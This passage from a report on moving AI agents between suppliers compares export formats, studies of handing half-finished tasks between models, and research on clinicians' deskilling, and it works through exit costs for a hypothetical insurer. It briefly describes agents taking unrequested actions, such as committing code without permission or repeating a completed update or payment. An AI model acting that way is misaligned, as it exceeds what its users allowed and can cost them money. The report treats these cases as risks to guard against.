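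There is little evidence that Agent Spec is used outside Oracle, where all the paper's authors work. Oracle has announced an integration with Opik, a tool for observing and evaluating agents. A user asked for native support in LangGraph in a post on LangChain's forum, *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec) integration with LangGraph*. Native support would make customers less dependent on the adapter.

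The format is also still changing. A recent release rejects properties with empty titles and, by default, does not load one type of local tool connection. An insurer that saved a definition in case of a future exit would need to check from time to time that it still loads.

### Instruction files and skill folders

AGENTS.md, a far simpler format, is a text file in a software project with instructions for coding agents on which commands to run, which files to leave alone and how to check their work. It has no required fields. OpenAI created it for its coding agent, Codex, then contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic AI Foundation*, reports that over 60,000 open-source projects use it and lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI among the tools that read it.

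Moving such a file takes almost no effort. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md instead, but Griffiths (2026) notes in *Measuring AGENTS.md* that a single line in that file can import the shared one. But Codex by default cuts off combined instructions after 32 kibibytes, so the model may never receive rules at the end of a very long set. Larger projects can also have several AGENTS.md files in different folders, and agents may combine them differently.

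*Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) summarises research on whether these files help, which has produced mixed results. In one study of 124 coding tasks, the median run was about 29% faster with the file. Another study, of four coding agents, found higher costs and no significant improvement in success. But the agents in that study generally followed specific instructions, which is encouraging for a customer that wants to give its rules to a new agent.

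A skill adds a procedure to the general instructions. It is a folder with a SKILL.md file, whose header gives the skill's name and describes when to use it. The agent reads the headers at the start and opens the rest only when a task requires it. The insurer could put its food-spoilage rules in one such folder, along with a script that calculates payouts and a price list. Since the folder contains ordinary files, an employee could also read the rules and settle a claim by hand.

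Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 different SKILL.md files from public projects. They checked the files automatically and found at least one defect in 91.8%, but that figure includes harmless faults such as repeating the skill's name as a heading. Only 5.8% contained an obvious obstacle to moving the skill elsewhere, such as the name of a particular model or a command that works on only one operating system.

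Less obvious dependencies matter more. In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran the same workday-scheduling skill with the same Gemini model in two runtimes. It scored 100 in one and 0 in the other. The second runtime put long tool documentation before the skill, and the model then made a formatting error that left its answer unreadable. In another test, a skill for making slides recommended a programming library. Two strong models scored 100 with the skill, but a smaller one repeatedly tried to run the library as a command. Without the skill, the smaller model used a different library and scored 95.

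These are extreme cases, but across eight models, adding a skill lowered performance on 15% of tasks. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), predicting when a skill written for one agent will be safe and useful on another is an open problem.

### Rules outside the model's control

Some rules are too important to depend on how a model interprets a text file. *GENESIS*, by Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues (2026), describes a system in which agents write and test software for mobile phone networks. The system consists of specialist agents, skills and "hooks", which are commands that the runtime executes automatically before or after an agent acts. A hook can block an unsafe action on a real radio whatever the model has decided.

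The paper maps all three onto five runtimes. A specialist is a Markdown file in Claude Code, an "AssistantAgent" object in AutoGen and a graph node in LangGraph, but the text of its instructions can stay the same. A skill that hands its exact steps to a script needs only a new wrapper. Hooks are the hardest to move because runtimes differ in which events can trigger a hook and in how a hook can stop an action. Claude Code offers 29 such events, of which GENESIS uses five.

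The first version of GENESIS runs in Claude Code, so the mapping is only a plan for moving it, but it is still useful to a customer preparing to switch. Suppose the insurer has a hook that blocks any payment above 500 dollars without an employee's approval. If the new runtime has no equivalent, the insurer could copy the rule into the instructions, but the model might not follow it. Enforcing the limit in the payment system would be safer, and the limit would then apply whichever agent the insurer used.

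### Letta's agent file

Letta, which makes software for agents with lasting memory, has an agent file format (.af) that contains much more of a working agent than an Agent Spec definition does. According to Letta's *AgentFile (.af)*, the file packages the agent's instructions, editable memory, model settings and tools, including the tools' code. The schema published by Agent File also includes the message history and the settings for the embedding model, which the agent uses to search its notes.

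The editable memory consists of blocks of text that are always in the model's context. The insurer's agent might have one block about its role and another that lists repair firms with unusual billing habits. Generative Computing's *Letta / MemGPT Dialect*, an outside guide to the format, reports that each block is limited to 2,000 characters and that the file does not yet include "archival memory", the larger store that the agent searches when needed. An agent with two years of claims notes would probably keep most of them in archival memory, so the insurer would have to export them separately.

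Customers can move an agent file between Letta's cloud service and their own Letta server, so the insurer could stop using Letta's hosting and keep the same software. Moving to different software is harder. Letta's *Agent File* says other frameworks could "theoretically" load the format, but they would have to convert memory blocks and other features they lack. At least one outside tool, pynydus, can parse the files, and it also accepts archival memory from a separate export.

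### Portable AI Memory

Portable AI Memory (PAM) is a format for the information an assistant holds about its user, and it does not describe the agent itself. Daniel Gines, an engineer, published version 1.0 under open licences in February 2026. *Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) compares the format with vCard, which lets people move their contacts between address books.

A PAM file has to contain a list of memories. Portable AI Memory's *Schema Overview* treats conversations and embeddings as optional additions. Each memory can record where it came from, when the assistant saved it and how certain it is. For two of the notes that Clara, the translator in Ghent, wants to move, the main fields might look like this:

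| Field | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Allergic to penicillin | Anxious before deadlines |
| Type | Fact | Context |
| Origin | Clara stated it | A model inferred it |
| Created | 14 January | 3 October |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Unlike a pasted list of notes, this would let her new assistant rely on the allergy entry and treat the anxiety entry as a guess. The confidence figures need more caution, since 0.60 may indicate different levels of certainty in two companies' models.

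Each note also has a hash, a short code calculated from its text that reveals any later change. If Clara exports 500 notes, the new assistant can check that all 500 arrived intact, but it cannot tell whether the old supplier left out another hundred or whether a note was wrong from the beginning.

PAM depends on converters because the large assistants export data in their own formats. In Portable AI Memory's *The AI Memory Portability Problem*, Gines explains that the software kit can convert these exports but does not select which parts of a conversation to save as memories. That usually takes a language model, and two models may select different parts. Gines also acknowledges that developers and memory systems still need to adopt the format.

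Competing proposals followed within months. *AIMEM Bundle* (2026) defines a container for memories and a way to move it, and *The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026) proposes memories that the user's device encrypts. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that have not become standards. In July, *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), a paper from the software company MacPaw, proposed another open format, Portable Memory. The competition matters less than it would for most software because a new assistant can often interpret an unfamiliar file. However, a company can cite the lack of an agreed format as a reason to support none of them.

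### What the files leave out

None of these formats contains everything the insurer would need to continue its agent's work.

| Component | Agent Spec | AGENTS.md and skills | Letta's agent file | PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only those the assistant has remembered |
| Tools | Descriptions and addresses | Scripts, in skill folders | Descriptions and code | No |
| Credentials | Removed on export | Should not be included | Blanked on export | No |
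| Agent memory | No | Only what someone writes down | Memory blocks, but not the archive | Yes |
| Session state | No | No | Message history | Conversations, if included |
| Embeddings | No | No | Settings only | Optional |
| Model | Name and settings | No | Name and settings | No |

TinyFish, which sells web agents, argues that portable definitions omit everything an agent has learned since it began its first task. This is a fair criticism of Agent Spec, which originally left memory to plugins. Newer versions can specify a database for lasting storage but do not move its contents. TinyFish goes too far in claiming that nobody is working on the problem, since Letta and PAM both are.

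A successor needs its own credentials anyway, so it doesn't matter that the old ones are missing. But the insurer needs a list of the credentials to replace. Agent Spec helps because the person loading a file has to supply the missing values explicitly.

Tasks still running at the time of export are a more serious gap. Letta's message history might show that the agent asked the bank to pay a claim, but not whether the payment went through after the export. The insurer has to check with the bank before a successor agent resumes work on the claim.

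Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which software uses to find notes on similar subjects. PAM records which model produced the embeddings, because searching them with a different model would give meaningless results. Losing the embeddings is usually harmless if the text survives, since the new system can calculate its own. But it may then rank the notes differently and fail to retrieve the one about the repair firm that bills in two parts.

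Adjustments for a particular model are the hardest omission to notice because many of them are not in the customer's files. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. One of them, OpenCode, chooses among nine sets of basic instructions depending on the model. Hermes sends extra rules about using tools to GPT, Gemini and several other model families but never to Claude. In code comments, its developers cite failures they had observed. Codex can download new basic instructions for each model from OpenAI's servers.

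Suppose a team moves from Claude Code to Mistral Vibe and keeps the same AGENTS.md. Claude Code's instructions to its model forbid committing changes (saving them to the project's permanent history) unless the user asks. Mistral Vibe's instructions dropped a similar ban between April and July 2026 and now explain how to commit. The new agent may therefore commit changes without being asked, which the team never permitted but never had to forbid. The team could add the rule to AGENTS.md before the move, though the new agent might still not follow it.

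### Common core or vendor extensions

If a format included only what every runtime supports, its agents would be easy to move but would lack useful features. If Agent Spec had been limited to what all four tested frameworks can run, it would have no flows. The insurer could then only ask its agent to check for fraud before paying, whereas a flow enforces that order.

The usual alternative is to let each vendor add its own features. Agent Spec accepts plugins and "built-in tools" that exist in only one runtime. If the claims agent depends on its supplier's built-in search, the insurer can export a valid file, but no competitor can fully run it.

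Skills acquired such additions quickly. When Anthropic's specification became an open standard, the programmer Willison (2025) praised its brevity but called it "quite heavily under-specified". One of its fields can hold any extra information a vendor wants to store. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of 163 research skills, 25 use that field for settings that only a particular runtime can read. The library's documentation warns that one formatting mistake in the field silently disables the checks and credentials the settings were meant to provide.

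The main danger of extensions is that they can fail silently. *Frontmatter Compatibility*, a guide to skill headers, explains that platforms ignore one another's additional fields without warning. This is harmless for a display colour but not for a rule that requires an employee's approval. A format could let the author mark a field as essential, so that a runtime that does not support it will not load the file. The insurer would then discover the problem on the day of the move rather than after the first wrong payment.

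MacPaw's *Portable Memory* includes "lossless superset" among its design principles because "interchange formats die when adoption costs data". If the new system cannot use a field, keeping it still lets a person read it and lets the customer go back to the old system, but it does not make the feature that depended on it work.

Chen and colleagues suggest keeping one general version of a skill and generating a separate variant for each combination of model and runtime. Their system, SkVM, tests each combination on 26 basic abilities and then rewrites the skill to suit it. This raised task completion by an average of 15.3% across the models and runtimes they tried. The variants can be as specific as necessary, because a customer leaving a vendor can discard them and generate new ones from the original.

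The insurer could do much the same by hand. It would keep its claims rules in one plain file and its corrections for the current model in another, with a reason for each correction. For example, the second file might include "Do not count the delivery fee twice" only because the current model kept counting it twice. When the insurer switches models, it can reuse the first file unchanged and test which corrections the new model still needs.

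## Tests of handing the work to another model or to people

An insurer that has exported its agent's instructions, notes and open claims still has to find out whether another model or a person can use them to do the work. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of this by giving one model's prompts, memory or half-finished tasks to another model. Medical researchers have tested whether people can take work back by measuring how well doctors perform without an AI tool they have become used to.

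### Prompts tuned for another model

Developers often tune prompts with software that tries many wordings on one model and keeps the one that scores best. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used 400 language-reasoning questions to test such prompts on other models. On average, the receiving model's accuracy was 1.4% lower than with its usual prompt, and about 90% of its answers stayed the same.

Individual prompts varied widely around that average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used chess puzzles, a prompt tuned for a model called Jev improved the performance of all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the others perform worse. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though by less.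 In a few cases they did worse than the original, untuned prompts.

These tests used short, self-contained questions, whereas most of a claims prompt is rules that apply to any model. The wording added for one model may not work with another, which is another reason to keep it in a separate file.

### Memory written by another model

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) wrote 48 artificial work histories, each with 160 questions. The answers were random codes, so no model could have learned them in training. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, turned each history into memory. Each model then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other's. The models wrote free-form notes in one version and filled in records with fixed fields in another.

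| Memory | Model answering | Correct with its own memory | Correct with the other model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The fixed records transferred between models with almost no loss. With notes, the result depended on which model handed over to which, mainly because Llama wrote worse notes. In a preliminary check, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the necessary facts and Qwen's kept 85.6%. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help. Goyal and Ray had predicted that notes would lose more than five points on average when passed to another model, but the data did not support this.

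A successor can probably read the old agent's notes well enough, but it cannot recover what the old agent left out. Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited notes. Using only the notes, they did not restore the new model to 90% of its normal performance in any of the 48 histories. With the original history available, Qwen reached that level in 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama reached it in none because it hit its output limit before finishing.

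The study covers one pair of small models and a scripted workload. Goyal and Ray also designed the record fields around the events in the histories, whereas an insurer can't foresee every field it will need. It would create a field for the date of a payout, but probably not for a repair firm's habit of billing in two parts.

Other experiments suggest that memories from another model are usually better than none. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), such memories helped coding agents, though the agents' own memories helped more. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a small model gained about 1.3 points on two sets of picture-based questions when given other models' memories, while larger models scored about the same or slightly lower. *MemCollab* (2026) found that copying memories directly between models can also lower performance, and suggests that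 memories mix useful lessons with the biases of the model that produced them.

Copying can save a lot of computing. *MIGRO* (2026), a memory system designed to move between models, eliminated 740 runs per new model that would otherwise have been needed to build its memory.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* suggests how much a customer could lose by leaving an agent's memory behind. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that take many steps and several tools. A GPT-4.1 agent completed 69.6% of the tasks without memory and 73.2% with guidelines drawn from earlier attempts. Some of the tasks are grouped, and the agent succeeds on a group only if it completes every task in it. On the hardest groups, the success rate rose from 19.1% to 47.6%.

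The IBM researchers who built this memory layer call it portable because it runs unchanged in four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. But they report scores for only one model and one way of running it. These results don't show whether guidelines learned in Claude Code would improve Codex. The researchers call for benchmarks that would test this.

### Tasks handed over halfway

An open claim is harder to move than a set of notes, because the successor also has to work out what the old agent has already done.

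KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied handoffs using 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with automatic tests. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points and had three models take over: the same Qwen model, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral. Across 2,172 runs, the successors received the unfinished code either alone or with a full record of the earlier work, a summary, or notes under fixed headings.

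Successors typically needed more than twice as many steps with the code alone as with the full record. Summaries and notes saved 20 to 46% of the steps. The effect on results was smaller. Qwen solved 46.4% of the tasks from the code alone and 52.5% with the full record, while Devstral solved 34.3% and 49.2%. These rates are inflated because at 61 of the 181 handover points the first model had already fixed the fault and the successor only had to leave the fix intact. Where work remained, successors succeeded in only 24 to 28% of cases, even with the best form of handover.

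Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, ran a much larger test of 58,000 runs on the same benchmark. They switched between a cheap and an expensive model from the same supplier, either Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The percentages below are shares of tasks solved.

| Handover | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Successor with the full record | Successor with the edited files only |
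|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger, Claude | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Weaker to stronger, GPT | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Stronger to weaker, Claude | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| Stronger to weaker, GPT | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

A weaker model taking over a task benefited from the stronger model's record, but a stronger model taking over did better without the weaker model's record. For Claude, continuing from the full record cost $1.61 per task. Discarding everything and starting again with Opus solved more tasks and cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work.

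This seems to contradict KC and Budathoki, who found that the record helped. The most likely explanation is how much stronger the new models were than the old ones. KC and Budathoki's three successors were all about the same size as the model they replaced, but Opus and Sol are much stronger than Haiku and Luna, so they inherited mistakes they would not have made themselves. A customer that moves to a much better model might therefore lose little by leaving the old agent's record behind.

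The results also depend on the type of task. When Ganz and colleagues tested web research with the GPT pair, the stronger model closed 95.8% of the gap when it took over with the full record, though this still cost more than starting again. An insurance claim is probably closer to research than to programming, since most of the record is evidence. The models in each pair also came from the same supplier, so these figures could be too optimistic for a customer that changes supplier.

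*AgentBaton* (2026) tested moving tasks from one model to another after 30% or 75% of the work was done. When a cheaper model took over from GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, passing on the whole conversation usually worked better than passing on a log file. The pattern was less clear when the cheaper model took over from GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reveal its full reasoning, so the successor had less to work with, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

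Starting again is impossible once an agent has changed something outside its own files. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A successor that begins from the original request will pay the invoice a second time.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models on 739 artificial tasks of this kind, which GPT-5 had begun. In one such task, GPT-5 might already have updated the delivery address on an order. The best successor, GPT-5.4, met 93% of the requirements on average when given an organised summary of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work, but it met every requirement in only 52.1% of tasks. This share rose to 57.9% with the complete history, and to 85.3% when Li and colleagues directly told the model the correct state of the task.

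Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out the current state of the work from a long history. An insurer can make this easier by keeping its own list of payments made and questions outstanding, so that a successor doesn't have to reconstruct one. Models newer than GPT-5.4 probably do better, but the list would still help them.

The organised summaries raised the share of fully correct tasks for all six models, compared with an equally long extract from the end of the conversation. But when Li and colleagues added a check on whether the model had reported the order's status correctly, five of the six did worse with the summaries than with the extract. For most of those five, the difference could be due to chance.

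In 114 runs with a summary that clearly listed the address update as complete, two models still made the update again. Both errors occurred on the same task, so they don't give a reliable rate, but repeating a payment is expensive even if it happens rarely. A payment system that rejects a second payment for the same claim would protect the insurer regardless of which model took over.

### Whether AI can rebuild what the customer lost

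Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that suppliers could once neglect their customers because migrations were so painful, but that AI now does the tedious part, so customers can negotiate harder. The CMA more cautiously expected coding agents to reduce the work of switching cloud provider.

The argument is convincing for software. Suppose the insurer's claims agent uses six connectors written for one supplier's platform. A coding agent can read them, write equivalents for the new platform, and revise those until they pass the old tests. The insurer doesn't need the old supplier's help, and it can check whether the new connectors work.

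But rebuilding is only part of switching to another agent. Suppose a move takes 30 working days of rebuilding, 40 of testing and approval, and 20 for employees to learn how the new agent behaves. If AI cuts the rebuilding to 3 days, the total falls 30%, from 90 days to 63. AI may also speed up the testing, but employees would still have to judge the borderline claims.

Knowledge that the insurer never exported is a different problem, which the handover experiments partly measure. In KC and Budathoki's tests, the successors were AI agents. Given only the code, they could often work out what their predecessor had been doing, but it took more than double the effort. The models Goyal and Ray tested could not restore missing facts from incomplete notes at all, though one of them usually could when given the original history.

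AI therefore weakens lock-in most for customers that have kept their own records. An insurer with two years of readable claims records could ask a new agent to search them for patterns, and the agent might well rediscover the firm that bills in two parts. If the old supplier has the only copy of those records, a better model can't make up for not having them.

Zinner (2026), in *Owned AI*, reaches a similar view from exit drills, in which a successor takes over the work without help from the original supplier. The briefing is mainly a conceptual argument, though it draws on eighty successor runs and on internal drills at its publisher, Future Shock, a small organisation. One organisation's test of itself is weak evidence about what a bank or an insurer would lose.

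Zinner contrasts two fictional teams on the Monday after a contract ends. The programmers can still explain their code because their discussions are stored with it. The policy team has all its finished documents but no longer knows which sources supported them, which corrections had become rules, or who approved what. Likewise, along with its settled claims, the insurer needs a record of which employee overruled the agent and whether the correction applied to one claim or to all later ones.

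Zinner adds that a company can own this knowledge even if it rents every model it uses. Running a model on its own hardware won't help a company whose corrections are scattered across employees' private chats.

### Doctors working without the AI tool

When Pentagon staff went back to querying data by hand in March 2026, nobody measured how well they did it. The best measurements of people working without a familiar AI tool come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

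In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was used. The study covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

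The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the tool and grew less attentive without it. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they grow dependent on AI.

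However, the centres' workload also rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, nearly twice as many as in the first. The doctors may have hurried, and the study did not record how long they spent looking. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) also considers the missing times important and thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment.

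Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. A loss of unaided skill should not by itself have lowered the rate when the tool was on. The drop could be chance, or the tool may have made doctors less careful even while they were using it, but a change in patients or workload would explain the declines both with and without AI.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal under the same title, accept the result but object to the alarm. They call the process "skill reallocation": doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular work with the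 AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis and that better trials should test it.

A Norwegian trial has since done so. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable.

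| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill and no lasting gain once doctors worked without the tool again. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations after the tool was removed. But the trial had too few doctors to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about five percentage points. These doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

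Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six Polish doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later got better results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI in only one study, a different Polish one. Loss of skill within a few months is therefore plausible but unproven.

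Neither result applies directly to the insurer. The doctors still did every examination themselves, with the tool as a second check. A claims agent takes over most of the task, possibly for years, so employees get far less practice than the doctors did. I expect their skills would decline more, but these studies did not test that.

### What a human successor needs

People and models need different things from an export. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the full record added roughly 80,000 characters to a successor's starting material, while the notes added fewer than 3,000. A model can read either in moments, and it saved the most work when given the full record. A claims handler would need most of an hour to read the record and about two minutes to read the notes, so short case notes matter even more if employees might have to take over.

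Even with good notes, the insurer needs enough people to take over the agent's work. If its 50,000 claims a year take 40 minutes each by hand, it needs about 21 full-time employees. Experienced staff also leave. If 15% of them go each year and their replacements only supervise the agent, about 60% of those who once settled claims by hand will remain after three years, and their skills may have declined.

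The insurer could keep some of this capacity by settling one claim in twenty by hand while the agent is working well. That would take about one full-time employee, whose decisions could also be used to test the next model. One employee could not immediately replace the agent, but could teach others to do the work.

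## What an exit standard for AI agents would have to require

An insurer can keep experienced staff and good case notes on its own initiative, but its supplier decides what an export contains. An exit standard would specify in advance what a supplier must hand over, in what form and by when. Nobody has adopted one for AI agents, though existing formats and laws cover parts of what it would require.

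### Session records and memory

A successor must be able to follow an open claim step by step without the old supplier's help, which is also the aim of Earendil's tests. The closest existing format is the *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* from Harbor, a framework for testing agents. It records each session as numbered steps. Each step has a source and a message, and may include tool calls, with every result linked to the call that produced it. Harbor can produce these files from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, so a common record already works for agents from three competing companies.

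Letta (2026) has introduced a shorter format that omits details such as token counts, for agents that read old sessions to form memories. The longer record is safer for an exit, because the insurer can shorten it later but can't restore what the supplier dropped.

ATIF has a field for the model's reasoning, but a supplier can leave it empty. Harbor's validator checks a file's form, not whether the file is complete. If an exporter removed the step about a suspicious receipt and renumbered the rest, the file could still pass. The tool in *What's New in My AI-MEMORY* (2026), which moves sessions among six coding agents, partly addresses this problem by recording the loss when it can't read a private format. A standard could require every export to list what is missing and why.

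Each note in the agent's memory needs a date and a source, so that a successor can tell an employee's rule from a model's guess. Portable AI Memory has fields for both. The Portable Memory format from Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues also keeps outdated facts alongside their replacements, so the insurer could see that a policy's excess was €150 until March and €200 afterwards.

The developers of these formats have not agreed on a common one. *memorywire* (2026), another proposal, finds that six open-source memory systems each define their own records. The AIMEM draft, Minh's *Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents* (2026), expires on 16 December. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that only one product, built by their own company, uses their format in production. A standard could avoid choosing among the formats by specifying the required information and leaving the file layout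 open, because software can convert a layout but can't supply a date that nobody recorded.

### Definitions, live tasks and test cases

Agent Spec covers most of an agent's definition. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a format that also includes backup models and memory settings. The draft has one author and expires on 27 December.

Neither format would reveal instructions that the supplier has hidden. The supplier may have good reason to keep the wording secret, but the insurer mainly needs to know what the instructions do. A standard could require the supplier to list any hidden rule that changes the agent's decisions, such as a rule never to approve a claim with an unreadable receipt. The insurer could then write its own version of each rule.

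Live tasks and permissions have the least support, although mistakes with them cost money soonest. For every open claim, the insurer needs to know what the agent has done, what it is waiting for, and which actions have unknown outcomes. One entry might be a €380 payment that the agent sent to the bank at 16:02 and the bank has not confirmed. The list should also name every credential the agent used and any limits on its authority, such as a rule that an employee must approve payments above €500. *What should survive when you change AI tools* (2026) lists five things that users should keep: project state, reusable methods, coordination, authority rules and evidence.

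A2A lets a customer list the tasks on one server. MCP no longer does, and neither protocol combines the lists from several systems. A standard should also adopt Zhao and Zhao's rule that only one copy of an agent at a time has authority to continue the agent's work.

Test cases are technically simple. A spreadsheet of a few hundred old claims with agreed payouts would do, and the insurer can keep it from the start. But the insurer also needs the old agent's scores over repeated runs as a baseline, and it must collect them before the service closes. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), comes closest to guaranteeing the chance to do so. It requires US federal agencies to have contracts that let them test a system regularly, using data that the vendor should not be able to see. It doesn't specifically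 require a final round of tests before an exit.

### Confirmed deletion and parallel running

The Data Act requires a provider to erase a customer's data after a successful switch, but the customer can't easily check that it has. A deleted note may survive in a search index, a cache or a backup. In Portable Memory, each deletion leaves a record that lists the derived data the system removed along with the note. A system that imports the memory file applies the deletions before it adds anything, so an old backup can't restore the note.

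Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues call this verifiable deletion, but that term is too strong if the supplier fills in the list. A digital signature would show who made the statement, but it would not reveal a backup that the supplier had forgotten. For claims with medical details, the insurer might want an outside auditor to inspect the supplier's systems.

During parallel running, both agents work on the same claims, but only the old one can pay them. The Data Act and the EU's rules for financial firms both provide for continued service during a transition, but neither bases the length of that transition on the time a useful comparison takes. That time depends on how rare the errors are. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects one claim in a thousand, the insurer has to compare about 3,000 claims, which takes 15 working days at 200 claims a day.

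### The insurer's exit in numbers

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the exit-cost accounting. Suppose that early in 2027 the supplier announces that it will close the claims agent in 60 working days. Because the supplier is ending the service, the Data Act gives the insurer no way to extend the deadline. It makes these assumptions:

- A day of staff time costs €500, and two employees do the rebuilding and testing.
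- Each supplier charges €400 per working day.
- 600 claims will be open on the day of the switch.
- Each delayed claim costs €20 in overtime and complaints.

In the first case, the insurer has its own instructions, but the supplier returns the memory and session records only in sealed form. Employees reconstruct the memory from letters and colleagues' recollections. They restart the open claims by hand, which takes 40 minutes per claim. They also spend 25 days settling old claims again to create test cases. In the second case, the insurer receives a full export and already has test cases, so employees only need to check the notes and the open claims.

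| Cost | Sealed state | Full export |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer fees | €0 | €0 |
| Rebuilding: instructions and tool connections | 30 days, €15,000 | 30 days, €15,000 |
| Rebuilding: memory | 40 days, €20,000 | 5 days, €2,500 |
| Rebuilding: open claims | 50 days, €25,000 | 5 days, €2,500 |
| Recertification: testing and approval | 65 days, €32,500 | 40 days, €20,000 |
| Recertification: parallel running | None | 5 days and €8,000 in fees, €10,500 |
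| Output lost in the gap | 1,500 late claims, €30,000 | €0 |
| Relearning | 20 days, €10,000 | 20 days, €10,000 |
| **Total** | **€132,500** | **€60,500** |

With sealed state, the two employees have 135 person-days of work to finish before the new agent can start. That takes them 67.5 working days, so the insurer has no agent for 7.5 days. With the full export they need 37.5 days, which leaves time to run the old and new agents in parallel for 20 days.

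The export saves €72,000. Spread over three years, this would reduce the most the supplier could overcharge by about €24,000 a year, nearly a quarter of its annual fee. The saving depends partly on the deadline, which the sealed exit misses. If a coding agent cut the first 30 days of rebuilding to 3 in both cases, both exits would finish on time. The sealed exit would then cost €89,000 and the exit with the export €47,000, reducing the saving to €42,000.

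The accounting leaves out the quality of the new agent's decisions, which could matter more than anything in the table. If the average claim is €300, the insurer pays out €15 million a year. If the new agent overpaid by 0.5% because it lacked the old notes, the insurer would lose €75,000 in the first year. Parallel running costs €10,500 and would probably reveal at least some of those errors before the insurer paid the claims.

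### DORA's tested exit plans

Financial firms in the EU, including banks and insurers, already have to plan for exits. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a firm to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients (European Union, 2022). The firm must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation of 13 March 2024, a firm's policy must require an exit plan for each contract that supports a critical or important function. Claims handling as a whole would probably qualify, though the insurer might argue that small household claims do not.

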